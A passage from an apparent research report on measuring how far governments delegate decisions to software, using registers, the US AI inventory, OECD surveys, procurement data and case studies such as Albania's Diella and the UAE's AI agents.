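Das and Guha's data can be used to estimate the total number of systems, including those a register leaves out. They compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database of government technology. Norway's register had 179 records, the European database had 65 for Norway, and they confirmed that 48 were on both lists. The Norwegian register therefore contained 74% of the Norwegian systems in the European database. If it also contained 74% of all Norwegian systems, the total would be 179 / 0.74, or about 242.

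The Chapman formula is a version of this calculation that works better when there are few matches:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of systems on both, and N is the estimated total. For Norway, N is 180 × 66 / 49 − 1, or about 241. The table applies the formula to all four countries that Das and Guha compared with the European database. The last two columns are new calculations from their counts.

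| Country | National register | European database | On both lists | Estimated total | Implied coverage of national register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 241 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 544 | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,602 | 5% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 25,484 | 6% |

The Norwegian estimate is plausible, with a 95% confidence interval of about 212 to 270. The Dutch interval runs from about 11,000 to 40,000 and is still too narrow, because it allows only for chance. The formula also assumes that both lists cover the same kind of system, that being on one list doesn't affect a system's odds of being on the other, and that the researchers found every match.

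The Dutch lists differ in scope. The national register accepts algorithms of all kinds, and nearly all its entries describe systems in operation. Das and Guha used only the European database's records with AI as the main technology, and about 41% of the systems in that database were pilots. A rule-based parking permit system could never be on both lists, but its absence from the European one still raises the formula's estimate of how many systems the lists have missed.

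The estimate depends heavily on which systems are counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 300 of the Dutch register's entries are for AI and only 60 of the European entries are for systems in operation. With the same nine matches, the formula would give 301 × 61 / 10 − 1, or about 1,835 AI systems in operation, instead of 25,484 systems of no particular kind. Six of the nine matches also had a status in the Dutch register that Das and Guha call "post-development", compared with 3.8% of the register's other entries, so some kinds of system were much more likely than others to appear on both lists.

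Missed matches have a similarly large effect on the estimate. Das and Guha used names, organisations, web links and descriptions to find 490 possible pairs across all the countries, then confirmed 81 by hand. They accepted a pair only if the records clearly described the same system, and they warn that differences in language, naming and level of detail could have hidden other matches. If the true Dutch overlap were 18 matches instead of 9, the estimate would fall to about 13,400, and with 90 matches it would fall to 2,800.

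An estimate can also be too low if the two lists overlap more than they would if compiled independently. The figure of 241 would be an underestimate if the compilers of the European database found some of their Norwegian cases in Norway's own register, and Das and Guha's counts don't show whether they did.

The three Dutch percentages have different denominators, so their similarity is no reason to trust any of them more. Open State's 2% uses an assumed number of impactful algorithms as its denominator, the Court of Audit's 5% uses the number of AI systems that 70 organisations reported, and the 6% in the table uses a total that comes mostly from mismatched lists.

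Capture-recapture could still work for delegated decisions if researchers built the lists for that purpose. Both lists would cover the same year and include only systems in use for decisions about individual people or firms. One could come from the register and the other from freedom-of-information requests sent without consulting it. Researchers would match systems by agency and type of decision, since the same system can have different names in different documents. They should estimate the number of systems separately for large agencies and small municipalities, because their chances of appearing in a register differ. A third list, perhaps from contracts, would let them check whether systems on one list were unusually likely to be on another.

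## Measuring growth from registers and OECD surveys

A register can grow because a government has started using more systems, or because officials have listed more of the systems it already used. For a register that lists only systems in use, the change in the number of entries between two dates is:

change in entries = (S − E) + (L − D)

S is the number of systems that started between the two dates, and E is the number that ended and left the register. L is the number of older systems that officials listed late, and D is the number of still-running systems that they removed from the register. S − E measures growth in use, and L − D measures growth in reporting. Suppose a register grows from 200 to 300 entries. If 30 systems started, 20 ended, and officials listed 95 late and removed 5 that were still running, then use grew by 10 systems and reporting accounts for the other 90 entries.

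None of the three series below includes all four numbers. Researchers can still remove some of the growth that comes from reporting by comparing the same agencies at both dates, checking what the rules required agencies to list, and using systems' start dates.

### Two growth rates for the US inventory

US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth at 105%, from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different 2024 totals, both published by the Office of Management and Budget.

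OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after the filing deadline. Five weeks later, the updated page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 from 41 agencies. Four late filers account for the whole difference of 376: Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The 105% growth figure uses the earlier total, so it counts the Justice Department's 240 cases from 2024 as new in 2025. The later total is the correct base. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) mixes the two totals and incorrectly calls 3,611 "more than double" 2,133.

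Much of the remaining growth comes from NASA, which listed 425 cases, up from 18. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had started listing research and development cases that it had previously left out. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded most research and development. But the 2025 rules exclude only basic and applied research, and agencies must list even that if its purpose is to develop an AI application for their own use.

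| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Total with the four late filers | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| Without NASA and the Energy Department | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The third row shows the combined growth of all agencies except NASA, about 51%. Correcting NASA's 2024 figure gives a better estimate of growth across the whole government than leaving NASA out. If NASA already had all 425 cases in 2024, the 2024 base should have been 2,540 and growth was 42%.

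The Energy Department's count rose from 79 cases to 340. The department attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to a clarification of what counts as research. The same thing may have happened again, but FedScoop gives no reason for the latest rise. The last row therefore shows how much one agency affects the growth rate. It is not a better estimate, because repeatedly removing the fastest-growing agencies would eventually bring the rate close to zero.

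The list of agencies also changes from year to year. Brookings counts 41 agencies with listed cases in 2025, nine of them for the first time. Since 41 agencies also had listed cases in 2024, at least nine of those had dropped out. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, avoided this problem by following the same 11 agencies, whose cases rose 94%, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Brookings says the government-wide total grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, which implies about 720 cases in 2023. If so, the total roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. GAO's method still counts it as growth when an agency lists more of its old systems, as NASA did.

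Officials have sometimes treated growth in reported uses as growth in use. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), writing as the federal government's chief information officer, announced that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" since 2023, but the inventory showed only that the number of uses they reported had more than doubled.

### Counting only the systems in use

Unlike the register in the formula, the US inventory also lists systems that agencies are still developing and systems they have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside rebuild of OMB's data file, breaks the total down by stage:

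| Stage | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| None of these labels | 338 |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other four from 3,611, which leaves 338 cases with no stage given. Pilots and deployed systems add up to 1,480, which is also 338 fewer than 1,818, so the larger number seems to include the cases with a blank stage. Brookings' finding that nearly 60% of the cases with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment is consistent with this, since the share in the table is 59% (1,919 of 3,273). Agencies had therefore fully deployed between 1,040 and 1,378 cases, or 29% to 38% of all 3,611, depending on how many of the blank-stage cases were deployed.

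Counting only live systems can also raise the growth rate. The health department, HHS, had 271 cases in 2024, with 104 in operation and 35 more in "implementation and assessment". In 2025 it had 447, of which it had deployed or piloted about 255, according to CDO Magazine. The total grew by 65%, while the live cases grew by 83% if the "implementation and assessment" cases were pilots, and by more if they weren't. However, OMB renamed the stages between the two years, and the 255 may include blanks, as the 1,818 seems to.

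Retired systems will make the next edition's total harder to interpret. The 2024 rules required agencies to keep retired cases on the list, marked as no longer in use, but the 2025 rules let agencies drop a retired case after listing it once. If agencies drop all 314 retired cases and nothing else changes, the 2026 total will fall by 9% even though use has not fallen.

OMB's new rule for commercial tools has a similar effect. It lets agencies report 20 common uses, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code, collectively on a separate list. High-impact uses still need their own entries. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only commercial products of this kind and no individual cases. Filings like this may explain why Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted a filing, while Brookings counts 41 with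 listed cases.

FedScoop reports that a White House official said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Even a chatbot used that widely might add only one row to the inventory, or none. The 2025 total probably understates the spread of office AI and overstates growth at NASA, and the published figures don't show which error is larger. Understating office AI matters little for measuring delegated decisions, because drafting and transcription are advisory at most.

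The exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies applied in both years, so they do not distort the growth rate.

### The 445 high-impact cases

A count of high-impact cases should be closer to a count of decisions, since the label is for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies applied it to 445 cases in 2025, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 they had marked 351 cases as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the labels that "high-impact" replaced, so the apparent growth is 27%. Veterans Affairs accounted for 70 of the 94 additional cases, while the Justice Department's count fell from 124 to 114.

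The change in definition may hide part of the real growth. Brookings matched more than 1,000 cases across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 matched cases with one of the old labels, 175 received the new label and 32 did not. Eight cases without an old label also received the new one. The number of labelled cases in the matched set therefore fell by 12%, from 207 to 183.

Researchers can use this result to adjust the 2024 figure to the new definition. Reducing 351 by 12% gives about 310, and 445 is 43% more than that. The adjustment assumes that agencies would have relabelled the unmatched cases in the same way, which is uncertain because cases that keep their names may differ from those that don't. Still, the adjusted figure suggests that the number of flagged systems grew faster than the raw counts show.

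Repeating the count requires an exact match on the label, because a search for "high-impact" would also return the 110 cases labelled "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", for a total of 555.

The 2024 inventory came closer to measuring delegation than the 2025 one. For each flagged case, it included a question on whether the AI could carry out a decision or action "without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* reports that the 2025 rules dropped this question. Researchers have at most one year of answers, so they cannot measure the change in delegation among flagged AI systems.

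### The Dutch register before and after a filing target

The Dutch register's monthly totals show how a deadline can produce growth. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) gives these figures:

| Period | Entries at start | Entries at end | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1,034 | 1,306 | 54 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 1,306 | 1,450 | 24 |

The last total dates from 5 June, so the final month is incomplete. From December to May the average was 27 new entries a month, still half the earlier rate. December had the most, with 81, and January had 34.

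If entries followed use, Dutch public bodies would have had to adopt algorithms twice as fast in the autumn as in the following spring. It is more likely that officials were working towards the end-2025 deadline for high-risk AI systems. But that deadline alone can't explain the pattern, because in June 2026 the register contained only 41 such systems in total. Another 653 entries were in the "impactful" category and 757 were "other" algorithms. (These add up to 1,451, one more than the monthly total.)

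*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), a letter to parliament from August 2025, helps explain the rest. In it, the economics minister describes how the ministry's agencies first had to list all their algorithms, then classify them and decide which to register. The search for high-risk systems would therefore have turned up many others. Each agency with an impactful algorithm was to publish at least one by the end of 2025 and the rest by March 2026. The March deadline had little visible effect on the whole register, which gained only 32 entries that month, but it applied to only one ministry.

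The letter also shows that some of this growth came from publishing algorithms already in use. A task force at the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which handles business grants, found 38 such algorithms and published nine, raising the agency's total from four to 13, although the letter elsewhere gives the total as ten. In the formula, all nine belong under L. The competition authority had about 50 algorithms that it did not have to register and had published two. It planned to publish another 10 to 20 for the sake of openness, which would multiply its entries by at least six even if it adopted no new systems.

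Growth in membership explains less of the increase in entries. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the number of affiliated organisations rose 9%, from 471 to 513, while entries rose 40%. Many affiliated municipalities have published nothing, so a body can join in one year and add its first entries in a later one. Comparing the same organisations over time requires the number of entries for each one at both dates.

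The "impactful" category is a better measure of growth than the register's total because bodies have more freedom over what they list as "other". It grew 128% in 18 months, from 286 entries in December 2024, when Open State counted them, to 653 in June 2026. The whole register grew 138%. Both increases probably come mostly from fuller reporting.

### Rebuilding the adoption curve from start dates

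An entry's publication date shows when officials filed it, so researchers need the start date to learn when the government adopted the system. The dashboard doesn't include start dates, so researchers have to download the entries and count how many systems began in each year.

The table below shows an invented register with 200 entries at the end of 2024 and 400 at the end of 2025, all for systems in use. The figures in the last column apply if 10% of running systems are retired each year and officials delete the entries for those systems.

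| Year the system started | Entries at the end of 2025 | Estimated number of systems that started |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 220 | Not calculated |
| 2021 | 30 | 46 |
| 2022 | 35 | 48 |
| 2023 | 40 | 49 |
| 2024 | 45 | 50 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |

The register doubled in 2025, but only 30 of its 400 systems started that year. The other 370 were already running at the end of 2024, so judging by start dates, the number of systems in use grew by 8%.

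Even that estimate is too high because the register contains only the systems that lasted, which creates survivorship bias. If 10% of systems end each year, the 370 survivors came from about 411 systems (370 / 0.9). About 41 systems would then have ended in 2025 while 30 started, so use would have fallen by about 3% in the year the register doubled.

Survivorship also exaggerates growth. In the middle column, the number of systems starting each year rises by half between 2021 and 2024. But a system from 2021 has had four chances to disappear, so the 30 survivors represent about 46 systems that started that year (30 / 0.9⁴). After correction, the number rises only from 46 to 50.

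The most recent year has the opposite problem, because officials may not have registered the newest systems yet. Researchers can estimate this delay from older copies of the register. Suppose the copy from the end of 2024 had 30 entries for systems that started in 2024, and the copy from a year later had 45. If the count of systems that started in 2025 also grows by half, the total in use at the end of 2025 would be 415, a rise of 1% instead of a fall of 3%. Researchers could conclude only that this invented government's use of algorithms barely changed.

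The result depends heavily on how often systems are retired, and good figures on this are scarce. The 314 retired American cases equal about 15% of the 2,133 listed the year before, but this is only a rough guide because some of the 314 may never have gone into service and others may have ended before 2024. Researchers could measure the rate directly by saving a copy of a register every month and checking whether the systems that disappear from it have stopped running.

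Start dates can also make automation look more recent than it is, because when an agency replaces its software, the new entry may give the date of the replacement. Benefit decisions that the agency automated in 1995 would then appear to have been automated in 2025. The useful date for measuring delegation is when software first made that type of decision without an official. Dates in the American inventory can instead be too early, because the 2025 edition replaced separate dates for each stage with one field for the start of either operation or a pilot.

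### The OECD's count of countries

Countries are easier to compare using the OECD's survey than using their own registers. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the number of member countries using AI in internal processes rose from 23 of 33 (70%) to 31 of 36 (86%), and the number using it in public services rose from 22 of 33 (67%) to 27 of 36 (75%). The OECD labels the two rounds 2023 and 2025, but the data for the second cover January 2023 to December 2024. The report therefore describes governments about two years before its publication, and before much of the recent progress in AI.

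Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland have answers only in the second round, but the totals alone still give a range for the original 33 countries. Of these, 28 used AI in internal processes if all three newcomers did, and 31 if none did. The same reasoning gives 24 to 27 for public services.

The OECD also publishes each country's answers, which replace the ranges with exact numbers:

| Original 33 countries | First round | Changed to yes | Changed to no | Second round | Possible range from totals |
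|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 (70%) | 7 | 2 | 28 (85%) | 28 to 31 |
| Public services | 22 (67%) | 6 | 3 | 25 (76%) | 24 to 27 |

The newcomers hardly affected the percentages. The countries that changed to "no" are a bigger concern. Colombia and Hungary stopped reporting AI in internal processes, and Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden stopped reporting it in public services. It seems more likely that a different official answered or read the question differently than that a government abandoned every AI system in its services. If so, some of the changes to "yes" may be misreadings too. If every change were an accident, equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as the seven to two for internal processes would occur 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the six to three for public services about half the time. The rise in internal processes is probably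 real, given what else happened in those years, but the survey alone is weak evidence for it, and even weaker evidence for a rise in public services.

The survey will also be less able to detect growth in future, because a country answers "yes" whether it has one system or a thousand, and 35 of the 36 countries already use AI in at least one area of government. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the survey has no American data to compare with the 3,611 cases in the American inventory.

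Registers offer only a limited check on the survey answers. The OECD counts six member countries with an open algorithm register: Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. But Canada did not publish its federal AI register until after the period the data cover, so the OECD may have counted something else, such as Canada's published impact assessments.

### Asking whether software decides

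The OECD survey records whether a government uses AI, so a "yes" does not show whether the AI makes binding decisions. The OECD's example for public services is Askur, an Icelandic chatbot that handles 90% of the public's correspondence with the central government portal. A government that used AI to refuse pensions would also count as a "yes".

The OECD survey can record a "no" for a country that has delegated many decisions to software. The OECD's table has a "no" for Sweden under public services in the latest round, although software made 121 million decisions there in 2019, none of them with AI. The Netherlands has a "no" in both rounds, despite DUO's automated student finance awards. Both answers could be correct, because the question may not cover rule-based software.

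The question below is new. The idea of action without direct human involvement comes from the 2024 American inventory, but here it applies to all software and to named types of decision.

> In 2026, did any central government body issue decisions of the following types that took effect without an official acting on the individual case? Please include all software, whether or not you consider it AI. Answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each type.
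>
> - Income tax assessments
> - Unemployment benefits
> - Student grants or loans
> - Driving licences
> - Traffic fines
> - Residence permits
>
> For each "yes", please state:
>
> 1. The agency, how many decisions of this type it issued, and how many took effect in this way.
> 2. Whether the software could refuse an application or impose a charge or penalty, or could only approve.
> 3. Whether the software applied rules written by people, used a model trained on data, or did both.
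> 4. The year the agency first issued decisions of this type in this way.
>
> Please also answer the opening question for 2024, using the same definitions.

The fixed list stops a country from answering "yes" because of one trivial process, and it lets the count grow after the first "yes". Asking about types of decision also avoids the problem of replaced software, since the fourth item records when the practice began. Having countries answer again for 2024 guards against the effects of staff changes, because any difference from a country's original 2024 answer comes from reporting.

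The OECD usually works through the ministries responsible for digital government, which may not know how a tax or benefits agency closes its cases. Many would have to forward the question or answer "don't know". Researchers could treat the "don't know" answers like the unknown grades on the authority scale and publish a range. Before using the question widely, they could first test it in Sweden and Brazil by asking about years for which auditors have already counted automated decisions, then comparing the answers with the audits.

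## Reading contracts, tenders and announcements

Governments buy or build systems before using them, and often announce them earlier still, so contracts and announcements can reveal plans a year or more before a register or survey records them. But they are evidence only of what a government intends. Agencies change their specifications, finish late and abandon projects, sometimes after launch, so a system known only from a tender keeps the grade "unknown" on the authority scale. Coders can record the level of authority described in the tender in an extra field, the planned grade.

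### What the procurement databases hold

Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) is the EU's official site for larger public contracts. A notice normally gives the buyer, a description, the dates, a product code and sometimes a value. Bulk files are easier to analyse than individual notices. The OpenTender platform combines data from TED and national portals for 35 jurisdictions, and its files cover 2007 to 2024, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that promotes open procurement data. Anyone studying 2025 or 2026 still has to use the original sites.

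USAspending, the US government's site for federal spending, shows both how much the agency has committed to a contract so far and the most the contract could be worth. In Britain, Contracts Finder holds many of the older notices, while Find a Tender has carried most new ones since a procurement law took effect in February 2025, so searching only one site would leave a gap in the time series.

The EU has no product code for automated decisions. A researcher can start with 48000000 (software and information systems) and 72000000 (IT services), then search the text of those notices for phrases such as "eligibility", "automatic assessment" and "without manual intervention". Local terms also help, such as *Dunkelverarbeitung* ("dark processing"), which German officials use for processing that no official sees.

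Searching for "AI" alone finds the wrong contracts. The Publications Office of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) research* (2025) is a Hungarian notice for a contract worth 120 million forints. A keyword search would count it as a purchase of AI, but its product code is for conducting surveys. The same search would miss a rules engine that refuses loans if the contract doesn't call it AI.

A language model can classify contracts using more than their titles, but it also makes mistakes. For the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), GPT-5 classified 6,127,564 contracts, and the published dataset contains 17,865 AI contracts, or 0.3%. Because AI contracts are so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the contracts that don't involve AI, about 6,100 of the 17,865 would be false positives. Researchers who use such a dataset should check a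 random sample of both the contracts it includes and those it leaves out.

### Why spending totals mislead

In the largest recent American study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, but the contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion. Much of the gap comes from contracts under which the agency prices and places each order separately, so a forecast based on the larger figure would count orders that agencies may never place.

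The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value. This is useful because the US AI inventory exempts the department, but little of the money is likely to pay for decisions about benefits, permits or fines. The study's growth rates also need adjusting because its batches cover different lengths of time. The previous batch had 489 contracts from about 20 months, and the new one covers about 30 months. The total number of contracts rose by 256% between batches, but the number per month rose by only about 138%.

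*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 2,224 British AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and October 2026. The tracker belongs to Tussell, which sells procurement data to government suppliers, and it finds contracts by keywords in their titles and descriptions. Three purchases appear to make up 30% of the spending, and none is obviously for software that decides anything about a person. The largest is a £1 billion supercomputer that the Met Office, the national weather service, bought in 2021. Blackpool Council is the sixth-largest buyer, at £300 million, and the construction firm Hochtief is a top supplier with exactly the same amount, so this is probably a single contract. Transport for London and the transport technology firm Init also match, at £259 million.

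The British totals also change after publication. In February 2026, *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026), also for Tussell, reported 435 contracts worth £699 million for 2025. By November the tracker had 520 contracts worth £1.18 billion for the same year. Late notices could explain much of the increase, but the count for 2019 fell from 68 to 66, so Tussell probably also changed which contracts qualify. A forecaster should save each version and compare years only within the same version.

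Framework contracts can also inflate spending totals in Britain. A public body agrees terms with a group of suppliers, and other bodies then place orders under the agreement. If a framework has a ceiling of £100 million and buyers order £8 million of software, adding the notices together gives £108 million for £8 million of purchases. Just over a third of the contracts in Piggott's tracker came through frameworks.

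Much of the AI that governments use is never listed as a separate purchase. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025) found that public bodies mostly buy ready-made licences for lower-risk uses such as writing assistants and document management. When a supplier adds such a tool to office software that an agency already rents, the contract may still describe the purchase as office software. There may be no contract when an agency's own staff build a system. The engine behind the English student loan decisions is open source, so an agency can use one like it without buying a licence.

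None of these studies measures how long agencies take to put a system into use after awarding the contract. Researchers could measure this by matching award notices to the start dates in registers. Suppose they follow 40 contracts for two years, and 16 systems come into use in the first year and eight in the second. The share in use is then 40% after one year and 60% after two. The remaining 16 systems must stay in the calculation, because an average based only on the 24 in use would make the wait look too short.

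### Coding a tender for authority

The useful part of a specification describes what happens to the system's output. General words such as "intelligent" and "end-to-end" do not help. Official product descriptions can be coded the same way. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched its first four AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a task in several steps. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes each in a sentence. The first four rows below use wording from those descriptions. The last three are tender clauses invented to show clearer wording.

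| Wording | Planned grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "supports procurement teams" | 1 or 2 | Staff remain involved, but the agent may only supply information or may also recommend |
| "enhance data verification and tax review processes" | Unknown | Nothing shows who issues the tax assessment |
| "rapid access to vital information" for customer service staff | 0 or 1 | The information may be general or about one person's case |
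| "assists technical teams" with IT problems | 0 | It plays no part in cases about people or firms |
| "The system shall propose a decision for the case officer to approve" | 2 | An official acts before any legal effect |
| "The system shall issue approvals and send all other cases to staff" | 4 | Only approvals take effect alone |
| "The system shall issue refusal notices without manual intervention" | 5 | Refusals take effect alone |

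Some specifications let the agency choose later how much to automate, for example by setting the score above which the software approves a claim by itself. The planned grade is then a range, such as "2 or 4".

Technical requirements can reveal more about the role of officials than the description of the system does. A system that must return a final decision within five seconds leaves no time for an official to review it. Researchers can use the number of user licences instead of staffing figures to estimate the time available for each case. If each user works 1,600 hours a year, 20 licences for 500,000 cases a year would leave less than four minutes per case. The detailed specification is often on the buyer's tendering site, and researchers should save it before the tender deadline because it may disappear afterwards.

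### Four questions for an announcement

Announcements rarely contain a clause that a coder can grade. The new checklist below covers facts that a government would have to settle before software could lawfully make a decision that someone might challenge.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which legal act names the system as decider? | A law or regulation that lets its output take effect | A speech, strategy or job title |
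| Who signs? | A real decision letter and the procedure behind it | A promise of human oversight |
| What volume passes through it? | Decisions issued, by type and year | Visitors, questions answered or a share of "services" |
| Who hears the appeal? | A named body and a deadline | A general right to complain |

A law that permits automated decisions in general is enough if it covers the type of decision in question, even if it doesn't name a product. An official's name on the decision is not enough on its own, as the Dutch inspection fines showed.

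### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as the minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says Diella would assess each tender submission independently. Rejecting a bid or awarding a contract changes a firm's legal position, so software that did either on its own would be at grade 5.

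The president's decree did not give Diella that power. The German broadcaster DW reports that the 16-member cabinet the president approved did not include Diella. Article 2 made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the same decrees as creating a ministry led by Diella, so a coder who relied on that article could have answered the first question incorrectly.

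Semini (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Diella, which started as an assistant on the e-Albania portal, had helped people with about a million inquiries and documents. This is the best-known volume figure, but it counts help with online services and includes no known tender decisions. Diella's speech to parliament included the statement that it was "not here to replace people but to help them".

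The procurement system itself is late. Tirfax News reported that Rama expected it to be fully operational by the end of 2026, with AI involved in 95% of the process. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government page apparently from 2026, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn. But in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, apparently from November 2026, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the new system.

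According to that page, technology will support every step, but people will still make the decisions. Rama still wants Diella to oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets and the evaluation of bids. These tasks could give it a lot of influence, but the planned grade is 2. None of these accounts names a body that would hear appeals against Diella, and Albania may not need a new body if officials continue to make the awards.

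24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. Two other recent stories do not change the project's grade. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, and Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that an actor has sued the government over the use of her face and voice.

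### The Estonian robot judge

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked for a "robot judge" to decide small claims of up to €7,000. Both sides would upload their documents, the AI would decide, and a human judge would hear any appeal. Other publications repeated the story for years.

In February 2022 the ministry denied the story, stating that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition. The ministry was instead looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. The report had sounded like a real plan because it explained how appeals would work and gave a precise limit on the claims, but it identified no law that would let software give judgment, and no court had issued any such decisions.

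Researchers who keep a list of past announcements should record the robot judge as a false report. Counting it as a failed government plan would make real plans look less reliable than they are.

### AI agents in the Emirates

The Emirates' plan is more substantial because the cabinet has adopted it and set a deadline. In April 2026, the government pledged to move 50% of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". But the official announcement also describes AI as a partner "to support decisions", so the plan could lead to anything from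 grade 1 to grade 5.

The government's releases since then point mostly to the lower grades. Three of the four agents launched in May support or assist staff, and the description of the tax agent is unclear. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that the government's message at an August workshop for more than 100 officials was "Human leads, AI enables". In September, Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) reported on the Cabinet's own AI system, which is called an adviser.

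In late November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, and the government named 17 partners to supply it. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists targets that include training 80,000 employees, halving the time that government operations take, and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. None of the listed targets is for the number of decisions issued without an official. The announcements also don't identify a law that makes an agent the decider, a signatory or an appeal body, so all four questions on the checklist remain open.

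A government could meet the 50% target without delegating any decisions. Suppose it has 1,000 services and gives 500 of them an agent that answers questions and fills in forms. It would then have transformed half its services, while officials would still make every decision. Ministers have a reason to count generously, because the April announcement made the speed of adoption part of how the government assesses them.

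The deadline is also unclear. Two years from the first announcement is April 2028. But according to *عمر العلماء* (خليل, 2026), the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, set the target in October for "the next two years", which would mean October 2028. In November, Gokulan again reported it as "within two years". These may be loose repetitions of the original date, so a forecaster should use April 2028 and treat any later date as a delay unless the government formally changes the deadline.

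### Systems that nobody announces

Forecasters who follow the news can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking old rule-based systems. Diella was in the news around the world although it is not known to have decided any tender, while most people have probably never heard of the software behind Sweden's automated decisions. Brazil's benefits agency could start refusing maternity claims automatically without a press conference or a new contract, because its own staff could add the rule.

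To find these systems, researchers should list common decisions, such as tax assessments, student grants and parking permits, and look for the software behind each one, whether or not it has been in the news. Maintenance contracts are a good source because an agency has to keep paying someone to run a 20-year-old system. Notices for its replacement may also describe what the old system does and how many cases it handles.

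### How far an announcement should move a forecast

An announcement should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more common before real delegation than before nothing happens. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of successes with the feature / share of failures with the feature

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 50 past announcements led to delegated decisions within three years. Before any other evidence, a new announcement has a 20% chance of doing so, or odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a legal act letting the system decide accompanied six of the 10 successes and four of the 40 failures. Such an act is six times as common among successes as among failures (0.6 / 0.1), so its presence multiplies the odds by 6, giving 1.5, or a 60% chance. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.44 (0.4 / 0.9), which lowers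 the chance to 10%. The same procedure works with any list of real cases. With these numbers, Albania's plan would be in the 10% group until a legal act gave Diella the power to decide.

The four answers on the checklist are not independent, because a law that lets software decide often also settles how appeals work. Multiplying four separate ratios would therefore count some evidence twice. When there are few past cases, it is safer to use only the legal act and the volume of decisions, and to check how often they occur together.

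A repeated announcement should move a forecast only if it contains something new, such as a regulation, a named type of decision or a first monthly count. The Emirates announced the 50% target in April and restated it in May, August, October and November. If the April announcement had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would raise a forecast from 20% to 27%. Treating all five statements as separate evidence would raise it to 65%, although the later four added little about who decides.

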